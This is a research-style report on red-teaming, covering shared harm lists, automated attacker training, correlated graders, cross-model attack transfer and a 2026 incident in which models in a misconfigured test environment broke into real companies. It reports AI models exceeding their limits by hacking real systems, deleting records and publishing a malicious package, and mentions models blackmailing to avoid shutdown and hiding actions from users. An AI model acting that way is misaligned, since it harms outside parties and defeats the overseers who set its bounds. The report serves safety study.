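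Other practitioners looked more critically at the datasets they reused. One removed 100 prompts from HarmBench because he disagreed with how it treated copyright. Another noticed that a dataset of more than 100 harmful actions consisted mostly of rewordings.

### When a shared list helps

Overlap between lists does not prove that they narrow testing. Every developer should test whether its model helps people make mass-casualty weapons, and it would be worrying if some lists left this out. A list can also lead testers to try requests they would not have tried on their own. In 2022, none of Anthropic's 324 crowdworkers asked for harmful code, but a list with a category for code would probably have prompted someone to try.

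An invented example shows when a shared list helps and when it hurts. Suppose testers without a list miss any given flaw 40% of the time. If two developers' models have the same flaw and each developer runs one separate round of testing, the flaw survives at both with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. Now suppose both adopt the same list, which cuts the miss rate to 10% for flaws on the list but raises it to 95% for all others. The result depends on how much of the total harm comes from flaws that are not on the list:

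| Share of harm from flaws off the list | Each developer's miss rate | Flaw survives at both |
|---|---|---|
| No list in use | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| 5% | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| 20% | 0.27 | 0.19 |
| 40% | 0.44 | 0.37 |

If the share is below about 17%, the list is better by both measures, and above about 35% it is worse by both. In between, the list improves each developer's own testing but makes shared flaws more likely to survive at both. Developers in that range would have good reason to adopt the list, and they could never detect the increased risk of shared flaws from their own results.

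Nobody knows what share of harms falls outside a shared list. It probably was not negligible in 2022, when "Other" was a common label for attacks by Anthropic's crowdworkers. A developer can reduce the risk of missing these harms by reserving some testing effort for them, as Singapore's regulator did with its category for country-specific biases.

### How an attacker model learns

Automated red teaming usually involves an attacker model, a target model and a grader. Reinforcement learning, which is training by reward, repeats four steps:

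1. The attacker writes a prompt, x.
2. The target model gives a reply, y.
3. The grader scores the reply. The score r(x, y) might run from 0 for a safe reply to 1 for a harmful one.
4. The training program adjusts the attacker so that it becomes more likely to write prompts like those that scored well.

In the standard version that Wang and colleagues describe, the program is trained to maximise the average of r(x, y) minus λD. D measures how far the attacker's prompts differ from those it would have written before training, and λ sets how heavily that difference is penalised.

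This formula does not reward the attacker for finding a second kind of attack. Suppose every role-play prompt scores 0.6, every misspelled prompt scores 0.5, and the untrained attacker writes both equally often. The attacker that maximises the formula will write them in the ratio e^(0.1/λ) to 1. That is 2.7 role-play prompts for every misspelled one when λ = 0.1, and about 22,000 when λ = 0.01. At the lower λ, the developer would learn almost nothing about misspellings, even though they work nearly as well as role-play prompts.

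Chance also plays a part. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* uses a common method called group-relative policy optimization. The attacker writes 16 attacks for the same goal, and the program compares each with the group's average. If all 16 fail, the attacker learns nothing from them. If one succeeds, it gets an adjusted score of nearly +4, and each failure gets about −0.25. The next update therefore pushes the attacker strongly towards whatever the successful attack happened to do.

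### Rewarding variety

In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) found that their attackers tended to learn a small set of tactics. To address this, they split the task in two. First, a language model produced a wide range of goals, each with its own test of success. One harmless example was to make the target urge its user to exercise daily, tested with the question "Does this text urge daily exercise?" Then they trained an attacker to achieve those goals.

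The attacker also saw its earlier attempts and received a higher reward for successful attacks that differed from them. Early measures of variety had counted changes in wording, so Beutel and colleagues designed one that focused on style and tactics. Their attacks were considerably more varied than those from earlier general methods and still highly effective, both as jailbreaks and as instructions hidden in outside data.

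Wang and colleagues use quality-diversity search, which keeps the best attacks of many different kinds instead of looking for a single best one. They sort attacks into a grid of 154 cells, one for each pairing of Meta's 14 harm categories with their 11 attack styles. They compare each new attack only with others in its cell, so a very successful role-play prompt about fraud cannot replace a weaker prompt that uses slang. They also train four attackers and give each a different set of styles.

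The reward is the product of three scores: how likely the reply is to be unsafe, how likely it is to belong to the requested harm category, and how likely the prompt is to use the requested style. Suppose the requested style is slang. A prompt with scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 gets a reward of only 0.081, because it is unlikely to use slang. A prompt with scores of 0.6, 0.9 and 0.9 gets 0.486, even though its reply is less likely to be unsafe.

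Compared with earlier methods, this method raised the share of cells filled by 27.6% and the total harmfulness score across the grid by 26.0%. But the grid limits what the search can find. An attacker could fill all 154 cells without holding a long conversation, sending an image or finding a harm that Meta's list leaves out. Llama Guard 3 supplies both the harm categories and the safety scores, so the search cannot correct the grader's mistakes.

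### How much variety an attacker loses

*Attacker Diversity Reduction* studied an attacker model that earned rewards only for successful attacks. The attacker was a mid-sized Qwen model from Alibaba, and the defender was Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model. In each of the twelve rounds, the attacker trained twice, and then the defender trained to refuse attacks that had worked.

After every update, the attacker wrote eight attacks for each of 26 harmful requests from AdvBench. Another model converted each attack into a list of numbers representing its meaning. The study's measure of variety is the average distance between attacks on the same request, divided by the average before training, so 1 means no change and 0.75 means a quarter of the variety has gone.

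| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variety kept after twelve rounds | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Variety kept, comparing attacks of similar length | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| First attempts that succeeded, before and after | 4%, 85% | 0%, 58% | 0%, 77% |
| Share of final successes that used hypothetical framing | 79% | 63% | 32% |

The attacks did not lose variety steadily. In two runs they first became more varied, reaching 1.41 and 1.66, so a developer who checked early would have concluded that variety was increasing. Across all three runs, hypothetical framing, such as presenting a request as fiction, rose from 14.4% of successes in the first three updates to 63.2% in the last three, while disguised wording fell from 0.6% to 0.1%.

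These results are limited because all three runs used the same 26 requests, and the researchers decided to stop after looking at intermediate results. No run rewarded variety, so the study doesn't show how well rewarding it would have worked. Distance in meaning between two attacks is also only a rough guide to whether they expose different failures.

Shared blind spots between developers depend on whether separate attackers narrow toward the same kinds of attack. The three runs began with the same models and method but ended with different mixes of attacks. The attacks in Runs 1 and 3 overlapped by between 41% and 53%, using the same measure as for the topics of the three human red teams. So two developers could use the same models and method and still get rather different attackers. But hypothetical framing was the most common kind of successful attack in all three runs, which suggests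 that the attackers have some tendencies in common.

### Graders that miss the same failures

If a grader marks a harmful reply as safe, the developer doesn't record the failure. An attack model being trained with that grader also gets no reward for the reply, so it learns to avoid attacks that cause failures the grader misses.

A grader can miss a failure because it doesn't see or understand the whole answer. The grader in the diversity study could read only 2,048 tokens, or word fragments, so the program sometimes shortened answers before grading. A model may also reply in code or in another language, so MLCommons tells its graders to make a reasonable effort to decode such replies. A shared policy can cause a more fundamental problem. If a developer trains its model on a policy that overlooks some harm, and its grader applies the same policy, the model will cause the harm and the grader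 will pass the response.

Maple and colleagues found that their automated graders tended to flag safe replies as unsafe. This mistake is easier to correct than missing unsafe replies, because people who review the flagged replies will notice it. A developer that reviews only flagged replies will never see the unsafe replies its grader missed.

One possible remedy is to use several graders from different companies. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested this with nine models from seven families, including now-outdated versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama. In the main experiment, each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli took the majority answer of 100 people as correct.

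The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so by the formula for the effective number of testers, the nine models were equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. A majority vote of nine independent judges with the same error rates would have been right about 94% of the time. All nine models were wrong on 51 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered the effective number of judges slightly, to 1.94.

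A panel can still help if the developer accepts only unanimous answers and sends every disagreement to a person. In Kohli's experiment, this would have reduced the number of mistakes from 280 under a simple majority vote to about 29, where all nine models agreed on the same wrong answer, provided the reviewer got the difficult items right. But the reviewer would have had to check 681 of the 1,000 items.

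Kohli's tasks were also not about harm, and people disagreed on many of the items. On the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was equivalent to 2.67 independent judges. Results were similar on two other sets of language questions and on a test of which of two answers was better, so the problem is not limited to one dataset. These results don't show how many independent judges a panel of nine harm graders would be equivalent to.

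Choosing graders from different companies may also help less than choosing accurate ones. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two models accept the same false claim. If the models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the chance that both accept a given false claim is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

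The study used 15 models with public weights and read each model's verdict from its internal activity. Errors were less correlated in pairs from different families than in pairs from the same family (0.26 against 0.36). But both models in a cross-family pair accepted the same false claim almost as often as both models in a same-family pair (8.9% of the time against 9.8%). With a second way of reading the verdicts, pairs from different families did slightly worse.

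This follows from the formula. If two graders each accept 20% of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, they both accept a given false claim 9.8% of the time. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%, while keeping it at 0.36 and lowering both error rates to 15% reduces it to 6.8%. A developer with one good grader might therefore gain more by improving it than by adding a mediocre one from a competitor.

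### Is automation a new shared pool?

In published research, it largely is. The same few public lists, datasets and classifiers keep turning up:

| Work | Where the goals came from | What graded the replies |
|---|---|---|
| Beutel and colleagues | Goals written by a language model; a public Anthropic dataset | A language model; OpenAI's moderation tool |
| Wang and colleagues | Meta's harm categories; styles from Rainbow Teaming | Llama Guard 3 |
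| *Attacker Diversity Reduction* | AdvBench | HarmBench's classifier |
| Maple and colleagues | AILuminate's public prompts | Several language models, using AILuminate's standard |

The first row includes a direct link between two developers. Beutel and colleagues, at OpenAI, took some of their attacker's goals from Anthropic's published set of human attempts to get unsafe replies. Those goals would not have included anything that Anthropic's testers had not thought of, though the goals that a language model wrote might have.

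It is harder to know how far this applies to developers' current systems. OpenAI keeps its attacker, GPT-Red, private, so outsiders cannot tell which datasets and graders were used to develop it. Private attackers have some advantages over a shared contractor. Each one adapts to its own developer's model, and the developer can reward it for finding new kinds of attacks, which few contracts with human testers seem to do.

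An automated attacker that tries only a narrow range of attacks can still be useful if the people it works with tend to try different ones. If red teaming follows the pattern Almeida and colleagues found in mixed pairs of human and AI programs, adding an automated attacker to a human team will widen coverage, but replacing the team with one may not.

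## Do models from different developers fail in the same places, and why?

Models from different developers make many of the same mistakes on exam questions, and an attack that works on one often works on others. But the overlap is only partial, and most of the likely causes are unrelated to who tested the models.

### Shared mistakes on ordinary questions

Two models that miss the same question may have chosen different wrong answers. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often pairs of models chose the same wrong answer on questions both had missed. They compared 71 models on one public leaderboard and 349 on another. Questions on the first had three wrong options, so two models choosing among them at random would match a third of the time. The models matched 60% of the time. On the second, where most questions had nine wrong options,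 the models matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected by chance.

Those chance figures assume that every wrong option is equally likely to be chosen, which is rarely true of a multiple-choice exam. Suppose one wrong option accounts for 70% of mistakes and the other two for 15% each. When two models that choose independently are both wrong, they will pick the same option 0.7² + 0.15² + 0.15² = 54% of the time, not far below 60%. A mistake in the answer key would have a similar effect, because two models that both gave the right answer would be counted as sharing an error. Eckhardt and Lee showed for software that differences in difficulty alone can make failures coincide. The models do make the same mistakes, but some of the overlap may come from the questions.

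Matching wrong answers also don't show how often two models are wrong together. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, built a measure called CAPA that counts all answers, right and wrong:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that the two models give the same answer, averaged over all questions. It uses the probability each model assigns to every option, not just its top choice. Chance agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracies as these would agree. Suppose two models each get 70% of four-option questions right. Independent models would both be right 49% of the time and both pick the same wrong answer 0.3 × 0.3 × 1/3 = 3% of the time, so chance agreement is 52%. If the two models agree 64% of the time, CAPA is (0.64 − 0.52) /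 (1 − 0.52) = 0.25. A CAPA of 0 means the models are no more alike than independent ones, and 1 means they always give the same answer.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, and harder questions explained little of this trend. Kim, Garg and colleagues also found a link between accuracy and shared mistakes on two leaderboards. On the smaller one, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average matched on their mistakes about 14 percentage points more often, while coming from the same company added only 2 points. On the larger one, accuracy added 5 points and a shared company added 7. Newer models have since replaced nearly all of the models in these studies. If the trend has continued, today's best models make more similar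 mistakes than the models in either study.

The highest published correlation between models' errors comes from forecasting. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini for the probability of a "yes" on 568 questions whose outcomes were already known. Spiro defined a model's error as its forecast minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no) and found an average correlation of 0.77 between two models' errors. Spiro cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

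This is much weaker evidence than it looks, because both models' errors are measured against the same outcomes. Suppose half of the questions resolve "yes", and two forecasters independently enter random probabilities with a standard deviation of 0.2. Their errors will have a correlation of 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.04) = 0.86. A figure of 0.77 is therefore no evidence that the models forecast alike, and the human range is a fair comparison only if it comes from errors calculated in the same way on similar questions. All three models overestimated the chance of "yes" by 7 to 14 percentage points, which is better evidence of a common bias.

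### Attacks that work on several models

Exam mistakes are only indirect evidence about safety. Attack transfer, where an attack found on one model also works on another, is more relevant.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a public competition that Gray Swan ran with the UK AI Security Institute in March and April 2025. Nearly 2,000 people attacked agents built on 22 models from eight developers, without knowing which model each agent used. They tried to make the agents break rules in 44 simulated jobs, for example by leaking private data. About 62,000 of their 1.8 million attempts succeeded, and every model failed in every job it was tested in.

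Gray Swan then tried the successful attacks on other models. Attacks that worked on the more resistant models tended to work on the weaker ones too. Models from the same developer had similar weaknesses. With small wording changes, one attack worked in roughly half of the scenarios on three Google models and in a third of the scenarios on a Cohere model and a Meta model. The attacks also worked on two models that had not been in the competition.

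*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a follow-up with 464 participants and 13 models. This time an attack counted only if the agent also hid its actions from its user. Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on every model. The 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the others. Attacks that had beaten other models rarely worked on Opus 4.5. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, worked on Opus 4.5, though they worked between 25% and 64% of the time on other weak models. Attacks on the Claude and GPT models succeeded at least half the time when repeated on the same model, so an attack on Opus 4.5 may have been nearly as reliable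 against other companies' models as against Opus 4.5.

Differences in attack strength and model resistance would be enough to produce this lopsided pattern, even if the developers had nothing in common. An attack strong enough to beat the most resistant model would usually beat the others as well. Gorbett and colleagues give the limits for a similar case, in which one model errs 10% of the time and another 5%. Both err on 0.5% of cases if their errors are independent, and on 5% if the better model errs only where the worse one does. The competition results fall between such limits. A customer who backed up Opus 4.5 with another model would have stopped between 19% and 56% of the attacks that beat Opus 4.5, depending on the backup. Using Opus 4.5 to back up Qwen3 VL would have stopped all of the tested attacks that beat Qwen3 VL.

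The competition's design may exaggerate how well attacks transfer between models, because participants could see what worked on one model and adapt it for the next. Dziemian and colleagues found five groups of nearly identical attacks that worked on several models, and in four of those groups every attack came from a single person. The largest group worked on nine models in 21 scenarios. When one tester reused an attack this way, it exposed a weakness that several developers' models shared, whereas a blind spot is a weakness that testers miss.

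A competition can only measure the failures that somebody found, so a failure class that the whole crowd overlooked would not appear in the transfer rates. According to the developer Reflection's report on its own model, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan has repeated the competition several times, most recently in August 2026, with partners including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Several developers therefore share the crowd as a supplier. After the successor competition, Gray Swan gave each developer the attacks on its own models and on models with public weights, and only the British and American government institutes received the full set. A developer might therefore never hear of an attack on a competitor's model that would also have worked on its own.

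New test scenarios can also reveal failures in several developers' models at once. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) recall experiments from the previous year in which models from across the industry, including Claude, would blackmail a user to avoid being shut down. They add four more kinds of failure by AI agents, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud. A correlated blind spot would produce similar results once someone tested for it, but so would a tendency that every developer's training produces and that some of their testers had already seen.

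### What OpenAI and Anthropic found in each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their in-house safety tests on the other's public models, with some safeguards outside the models relaxed. If the two companies had different blind spots, each should have found problems the other had missed.

OpenAI (2025) compared Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 with four of its own models. The two companies' models often failed differently. On questions designed to provoke false answers, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the time, while OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini refused less often and made more things up. In tests of scheming, o3 and Sonnet 4 did best overall, but each model did unusually badly on some tests.

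The models also shared some weaknesses. One simple, already public way of rewording a harmful request worked on both Claude models and even more consistently on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, while o3 resisted it better. OpenAI's automated grader initially scored the Claude models as less resistant to jailbreaks than o3 and o4-mini, but staff who read the transcripts concluded that most of the gap came from the grader's mistakes. It had often marked tactful refusals as failures, especially Claude's. A test that one developer builds around its own models can make another developer's models look more different than they are.

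Another of OpenAI's tests replayed conversations in which human red-teamers had got OpenAI's models to disobey their instructions. The Claude models did better than o3. This is a rare example of attacks from one developer's testers transferring poorly to another developer's models. But the comparison is biased in Claude's favour, because conversations collected for having worked on OpenAI's models were bound to contain more of OpenAI's weaknesses than Anthropic's.

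Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that o3 behaved most robustly in Anthropic's tests of OpenAI's models, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini cooperated more readily with misuse, including by giving detailed instructions for making drugs. Anthropic did not find serious misalignment in any of the models.

OpenAI wrote that the problems Anthropic found generally matched its own research priorities. The main novelty was that some tests covered subjects outside those priorities, such as whistleblowing, "bizarre behavior", and spirituality and gratitude. OpenAI said these tests gave it additional confidence in its models. It did not describe any serious failure that was completely new to it.

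This result has at least two explanations. OpenAI may have had few blind spots for Anthropic to find, or the two companies may have had the same ones, so Anthropic's tests would have missed them too. The result is mainly evidence against each company having large gaps that the other's tests would fill. The unfamiliar subjects are modest evidence against shared blind spots, because they show that the two companies' in-house tests did not cover exactly the same things. A company also has an obvious reason to say that it already knew about the problems a competitor found.

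A second round of testing each other's models might have helped, and OpenAI and Anthropic came close to agreeing on one, The Information reported in September 2026 in *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI*. The deal reached the contract stage and then collapsed, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026).

### What could make models fail alike?

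Developers build a model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns from a large amount of text. In post-training, the developer tunes it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Either stage could give two models the same flaws before any red-teamer tests the models.

| Possible cause | Pattern it predicts |
|---|---|
| Similar pretraining data | Models overlap before post-training, and they share people's biases |
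| Similar architecture and training methods | Models with an unusual design fail in different places |
| Training on another model's outputs | A few pairs are extremely alike, down to their odd mistakes |
| Post-training data from the same vendors | Overlap grows during post-training, most of all between customers of the same vendor |
| Attacks already public | Well-known attacks work on many models, and new attacks on fewer |
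| Shared testers | Overlap is greatest in failures that the testers rarely look for, and between clients of the same supplier |

The evidence that similar pretraining data causes shared failures is weak. Goel and colleagues compared a small Falcon model with models of similar accuracy from Meta and Mistral, all before post-training. The CAPA scores were 0.04 and 0.02, barely above what independent models would get. Spiro offers some support from forecasting. Before ChatGPT came out, human forecasters were most biased on largely the same topics as the models are, with a correlation of 0.87. The models could have learned these biases from what people wrote. But the comparison covers only five topics, so the correlation could be a coincidence.

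Post-training seems to matter more. After tuning, CAPA rose from 0.04 to 0.17 for the pair with Meta's model and from 0.02 to 0.16 for the pair with Mistral's. Goel and colleagues suggest that the developers may have tuned their models on similar instructions. That fits part of the prediction about vendors, but the developers could have got similar data from public collections. Nobody seems to have checked whether models make more similar mistakes when their developers use the same data vendor.

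Some of the rise may also come from the measure itself. Two identical models that put 40% on the right answer to every question and 20% on each of three wrong ones would have a CAPA of exactly 0, because their probability is spread so widely that their measured agreement is no higher than chance. If post-training concentrates more probability on models' preferred answers, it can raise CAPA even when those answers stay the same.

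The results on architecture conflict. Most language models use a design called the transformer, but one version of Falcon uses a different design, Mamba. After post-training, the Mamba version had CAPA scores of only 0.07 and 0.06 with the models from Meta and Mistral, less than half those of Falcon's transformer version, so the unusual design went with different mistakes. Before post-training, however, the two Falcon models were more like each other than either was like Meta's or Mistral's. Goel and colleagues conclude that architecture may matter less than data and tuning, though one Mamba model is not enough to settle the question.

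Training on another model's outputs could explain a few extreme cases. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions both got wrong. The researchers knew of no public connection between the two. Agreement that high is very unlikely to be accidental, so one model may derive from the other, or both from a third. But nearly all pairs of models matched more often than chance would predict, and it is unlikely that nearly all of them have a hidden link like this.

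Publicly known attacks help explain why attackers try the same things on every model. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that some participants may have used similar attacks because they already knew the same techniques. But this does not explain why the attacks work. Developers can train against anything public, so a well-known attack should be among the easier ones to stop. Neither competition compared how often well-known and new attacks transfer between models.

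The competitions make it less likely that the things all developers share, such as text from the internet, fully explain how models respond to attacks. If they did, the models should be about equally vulnerable. In the successor competition, the success rate was 17 times higher on the most vulnerable model than on the least vulnerable, and a model's general ability did not significantly predict its vulnerability. Dziemian and colleagues think that each developer's training recipe matters more. For the same reason, although more capable models make increasingly similar mistakes on exams, their safety failures may not follow this pattern.

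Shared testers are the hardest cause to assess, because no public dataset groups failures by who did the testing. The limited evidence doesn't fit the prediction well. The failure that transferred widely in the successor competition was prompt injection, which developers test for constantly. In the 2025 competition, models from the same developer had similar weaknesses, which is consistent with the hypothesis, but shared data and training methods could also explain this, since a developer normally reuses those as well as its testers.

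Some vendors complicate this further by selling both training data and red teaming. If two customers of such a vendor have models with the same unusual flaw, the vendor's training data may have introduced it, or its testers may have overlooked it in both models. If the same staff did both jobs, they could have introduced the flaw and then overlooked it.

### Why common failures don't reveal a common tester

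Even a precise count of common failures would not settle the matter. In the earlier example of two pools, one good at long conversations and the other at less common languages, a shared flaw survived at both developers with probability 0.09 if they hired different pools and 0.41 if both hired the first. Suppose each model starts with 100 flaws and each developer pays for one round of testing:

| | Different pools | Same pool |
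|---|---|---|
| Flaws that both models start with | 82 | 18 |
| Expected flaws left in each model | 50 | 50 |
| Expected flaws left in both models | 7.4 | 7.4 |

Correlated failures alone cannot establish that shared testers caused them. Two models might start out alike and still share some flaws after different testers have removed most of the ones they had in common. Two other models might start out quite different but share just as many flaws in the end because the same testers kept missing the same things. If each model also had the same total number of flaws, an outsider who examined only the finished models would find the same counts in both cases.

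The kinds of flaws that remain could help show whether developers used the same pool. The 7.4 common flaws would be split evenly between conversation flaws and language flaws if the developers used different pools. If they shared a pool, 7.3 of the 7.4 would be language flaws, because that pool is bad at finding them. To use this, an investigator would need to know each pool's weaknesses in advance or compare developers before and after they changed suppliers.

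### When is a common failure worse than a scattered one?

Algorithmic monoculture occurs when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) and Bommasani and colleagues (2022) studied how this affects the people it is used to evaluate, and hiring is the usual example.

If ten employers each wrongly reject ten of the same hundred good applicants, they make a hundred wrongful rejections in total. If their mistakes are independent, almost certainly no applicant is rejected by all ten. If they all use the same software, the total is still a hundred, but every employer rejects the same ten people, who are left with nowhere to apply.

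Kim, Garg and colleagues simulated a hiring market with real résumés. Each employer interviewed the quarter of applicants it ranked highest. If 20 employers ranked people at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. About 20% got none when each employer used a language model picked at random from a set of different ones, and 75% would have got none if every employer had used the same model. Using different models therefore shut out far fewer applicants than using a single model, but still many more than random ranking would. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable for the job, in which case the models were right to reject them.

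Peng and Garg (2024), as summarised by Kim, Garg and colleagues, dispute that monoculture is always bad for applicants. They point out that employers still fill about the same number of jobs. Applicants whom the shared algorithm rates highly get more offers and can choose the job they prefer, so applicants may be better off on average even though some get no offers.

Whether AI models failing together is worse than failing separately depends on how the damage adds up. Suppose five banks use models from five developers, and each model has a 2% chance of a serious failure in a given year. The expected number of failures is 0.1 whether or not they coincide, and if each failure costs a fixed amount, the expected loss is also the same. But if the failures always coincide, all five banks have a 2% chance of failing together, compared with about three in a billion if the failures are independent.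 Failing together is much worse if customers of one failed bank could have moved to another, or if all five banks need the same few experts to repair the damage.

When a single failure is enough to do the harm, however, a given number of flaws does less harm if the models share them. Someone who wants help with a biological weapon needs only one model that will give it. If five models each have a 2% chance of containing a usable flaw, the chance that at least one does is 9.6% when the flaws are independent and 2% when they always coincide.

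## What happened when one evaluator's test environment failed for four developers?

In 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google broke into real organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were supposed to attack simulated companies, but the test environments had an open connection to the internet. All of the environments came from Irregular, an evaluator that works for all four developers.

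### The scenario

The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to find secret information hidden on another machine. They are meant to measure what a model could do for a hacker, so developers turn off the filters that normally block hacking.

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes one scenario in detail. The model had to help a malicious employee of a medium-sized company get data from a database the employee had no right to see. The model's instructions gave the company's name and the addresses of the simulated systems inside Irregular's network. Irregular had invented the name. It normally checks that such names don't belong to real companies or websites, but this time it missed a little-known website with a matching domain name.

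In most runs, the models stayed inside the simulation. In a handful, they attacked the real website, whose security was so weak that most leading models could easily break into it.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company in four runs. It had trouble reaching the simulated company, found the real one with the same name, and got into a database with several hundred rows of real data. Anthropic had told it in the prompt that it was in a simulation and had no internet access. OpenAI (2026) reports that its models were also told they had no internet access, and also attacked a real website that shared the fictional target's name.

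Irregular says such incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns. Anthropic's first count was six such runs among the 141,006 it reviewed, or about one in 23,500, which is consistent with that rate.

### From the first break-in to the last disclosure

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| January | An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 breaks into real systems |
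| April | The earliest of the three incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July |
| May | Google's Gemini breaks into three companies' systems |
| Early July | Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 breaks into a website and changes its database |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its models' break-in at Hugging Face, a separate incident |
| 23–24 July | Anthropic reviews its own tests and finds three incidents |
| 27 July | Anthropic tells Irregular |
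| 29 July | Irregular tells OpenAI |
| 30 July | Anthropic makes its three incidents public |
| 4 August | OpenAI makes its incident public |
| 5 August | Meta confirms its incident |
| 9 September | Anthropic discloses the January incident |
| 18 September | Google confirms its incidents |

OpenAI did not say when its test took place. EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* gives the date of Meta's. An Irregular spokesperson said the company had notified all the relevant developers in late July, according to Sabin's *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (2026). Google therefore knew for about seven weeks before saying anything publicly. The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) reports that Google had thought the incidents did not require public disclosure.

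### Where the accounts differ

*One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) dates all the incidents to May. That is right for Google, but Anthropic's began in January and Meta's was in July.

Irregular traces the problem to a single scenario, but Anthropic says its first three incidents came from three different scenarios, only one of which involved the matching name. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry, and 15 real systems ran it. In the third, an internal research model couldn't reach its simulated target, so it searched the internet for others and broke into a company's application.

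There seem to have been two faults. The matching name affected one scenario, and the open connection affected at least three. A different name would have prevented the Opus 4.7 break-in but not the other two.

The companies agree that nobody meant these models to have unrestricted internet access, but they describe the mistake differently. Anthropic calls it both a misconfiguration and a misunderstanding with Irregular. A person familiar with the matter told Sabin that Irregular and the developers had never fully agreed on procedures and safeguards. Another source, cited in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Gold, 2026), said that some tests give models limited internet access to imitate real threats, and that this set-up had gone wrong.

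Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, said in November that the isolation controls had not been configured for the tests, and cited time pressure. Irregular usually has 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations, so checking the set-up leaves less time to run the tests.

Irregular's account also doesn't make clear who found the problem. Irregular writes that it identified the break-ins during its own review and contained the problem after working with a customer. Anthropic says it found its incidents itself and told Irregular three days later.

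In an account published in August, Irregular said it had waited for "all relevant customers" to comment first, but Google had not yet commented. When Martin asked that month whether the flaw had affected other clients, Irregular declined to say. Irregular later said it had already notified Google by then.

The companies disagree most about the models' behaviour. Irregular sees nothing notable in how any particular model behaved. Anthropic at first described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. In September, after a longer investigation, Anthropic wrote that it had relied too much on what the models said they believed. It now thinks the models tended to explain away evidence that the systems were real, and that they pursued their tasks recklessly.

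Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise. Anthropic also reported that Opus 4.7 had deleted records. Sabin reports that Gemini stopped once it realised it had reached real companies. *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026) reports that Gemini apparently took no information.

### One fault at four developers

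This was a common-cause failure that came from one misconfigured test environment. Constantin argues that it shows a problem with managing suppliers, whereas four developers separately losing control of their models would have shown something about what AI can do. This usefully corrects the first headlines, because the four disclosures looked like independent failures of containment. But the open connection only gave the models an opportunity, and Anthropic's later findings suggest that the models' behaviour also mattered.

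The fault went unnoticed for weeks or months. Irregular sent its notices about three weeks after Meta's incident and at least eight weeks after Google's incidents. Anthropic didn't find the January incident until August.

The break-ins were hard to spot. If one run in 10,000 contains a break-in, someone who reads 100 random transcripts has a 1% chance of seeing one. Automated monitors also had trouble, according to Irregular, because they flag hacking and these logs consist largely of hacking that the models were supposed to do.

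The open connection should have been much easier to find, because it didn't depend on a model doing anything unusual. Before each test began, someone could have checked from inside the environment whether it could reach the internet. Anthropic says such a check would have helped and that neither company knew about the misconfiguration. Matthew Mittelsteadt, a security expert at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, said in Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) that preventing internet access was a matter of "basic control measures". Having four customers meant four more chances for someone to inspect Irregular's set-up, but only if each customer did its own check.

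The fault was an open connection that let the models reach outside the test environments. The case doesn't show that Irregular's tests were too alike or that they missed the same flaws in every model. More varied tests in the same environments would have had the same open connection. Four developers could also run identical tests in properly sealed environments and have no break-ins, while still sharing every blind spot in those tests.

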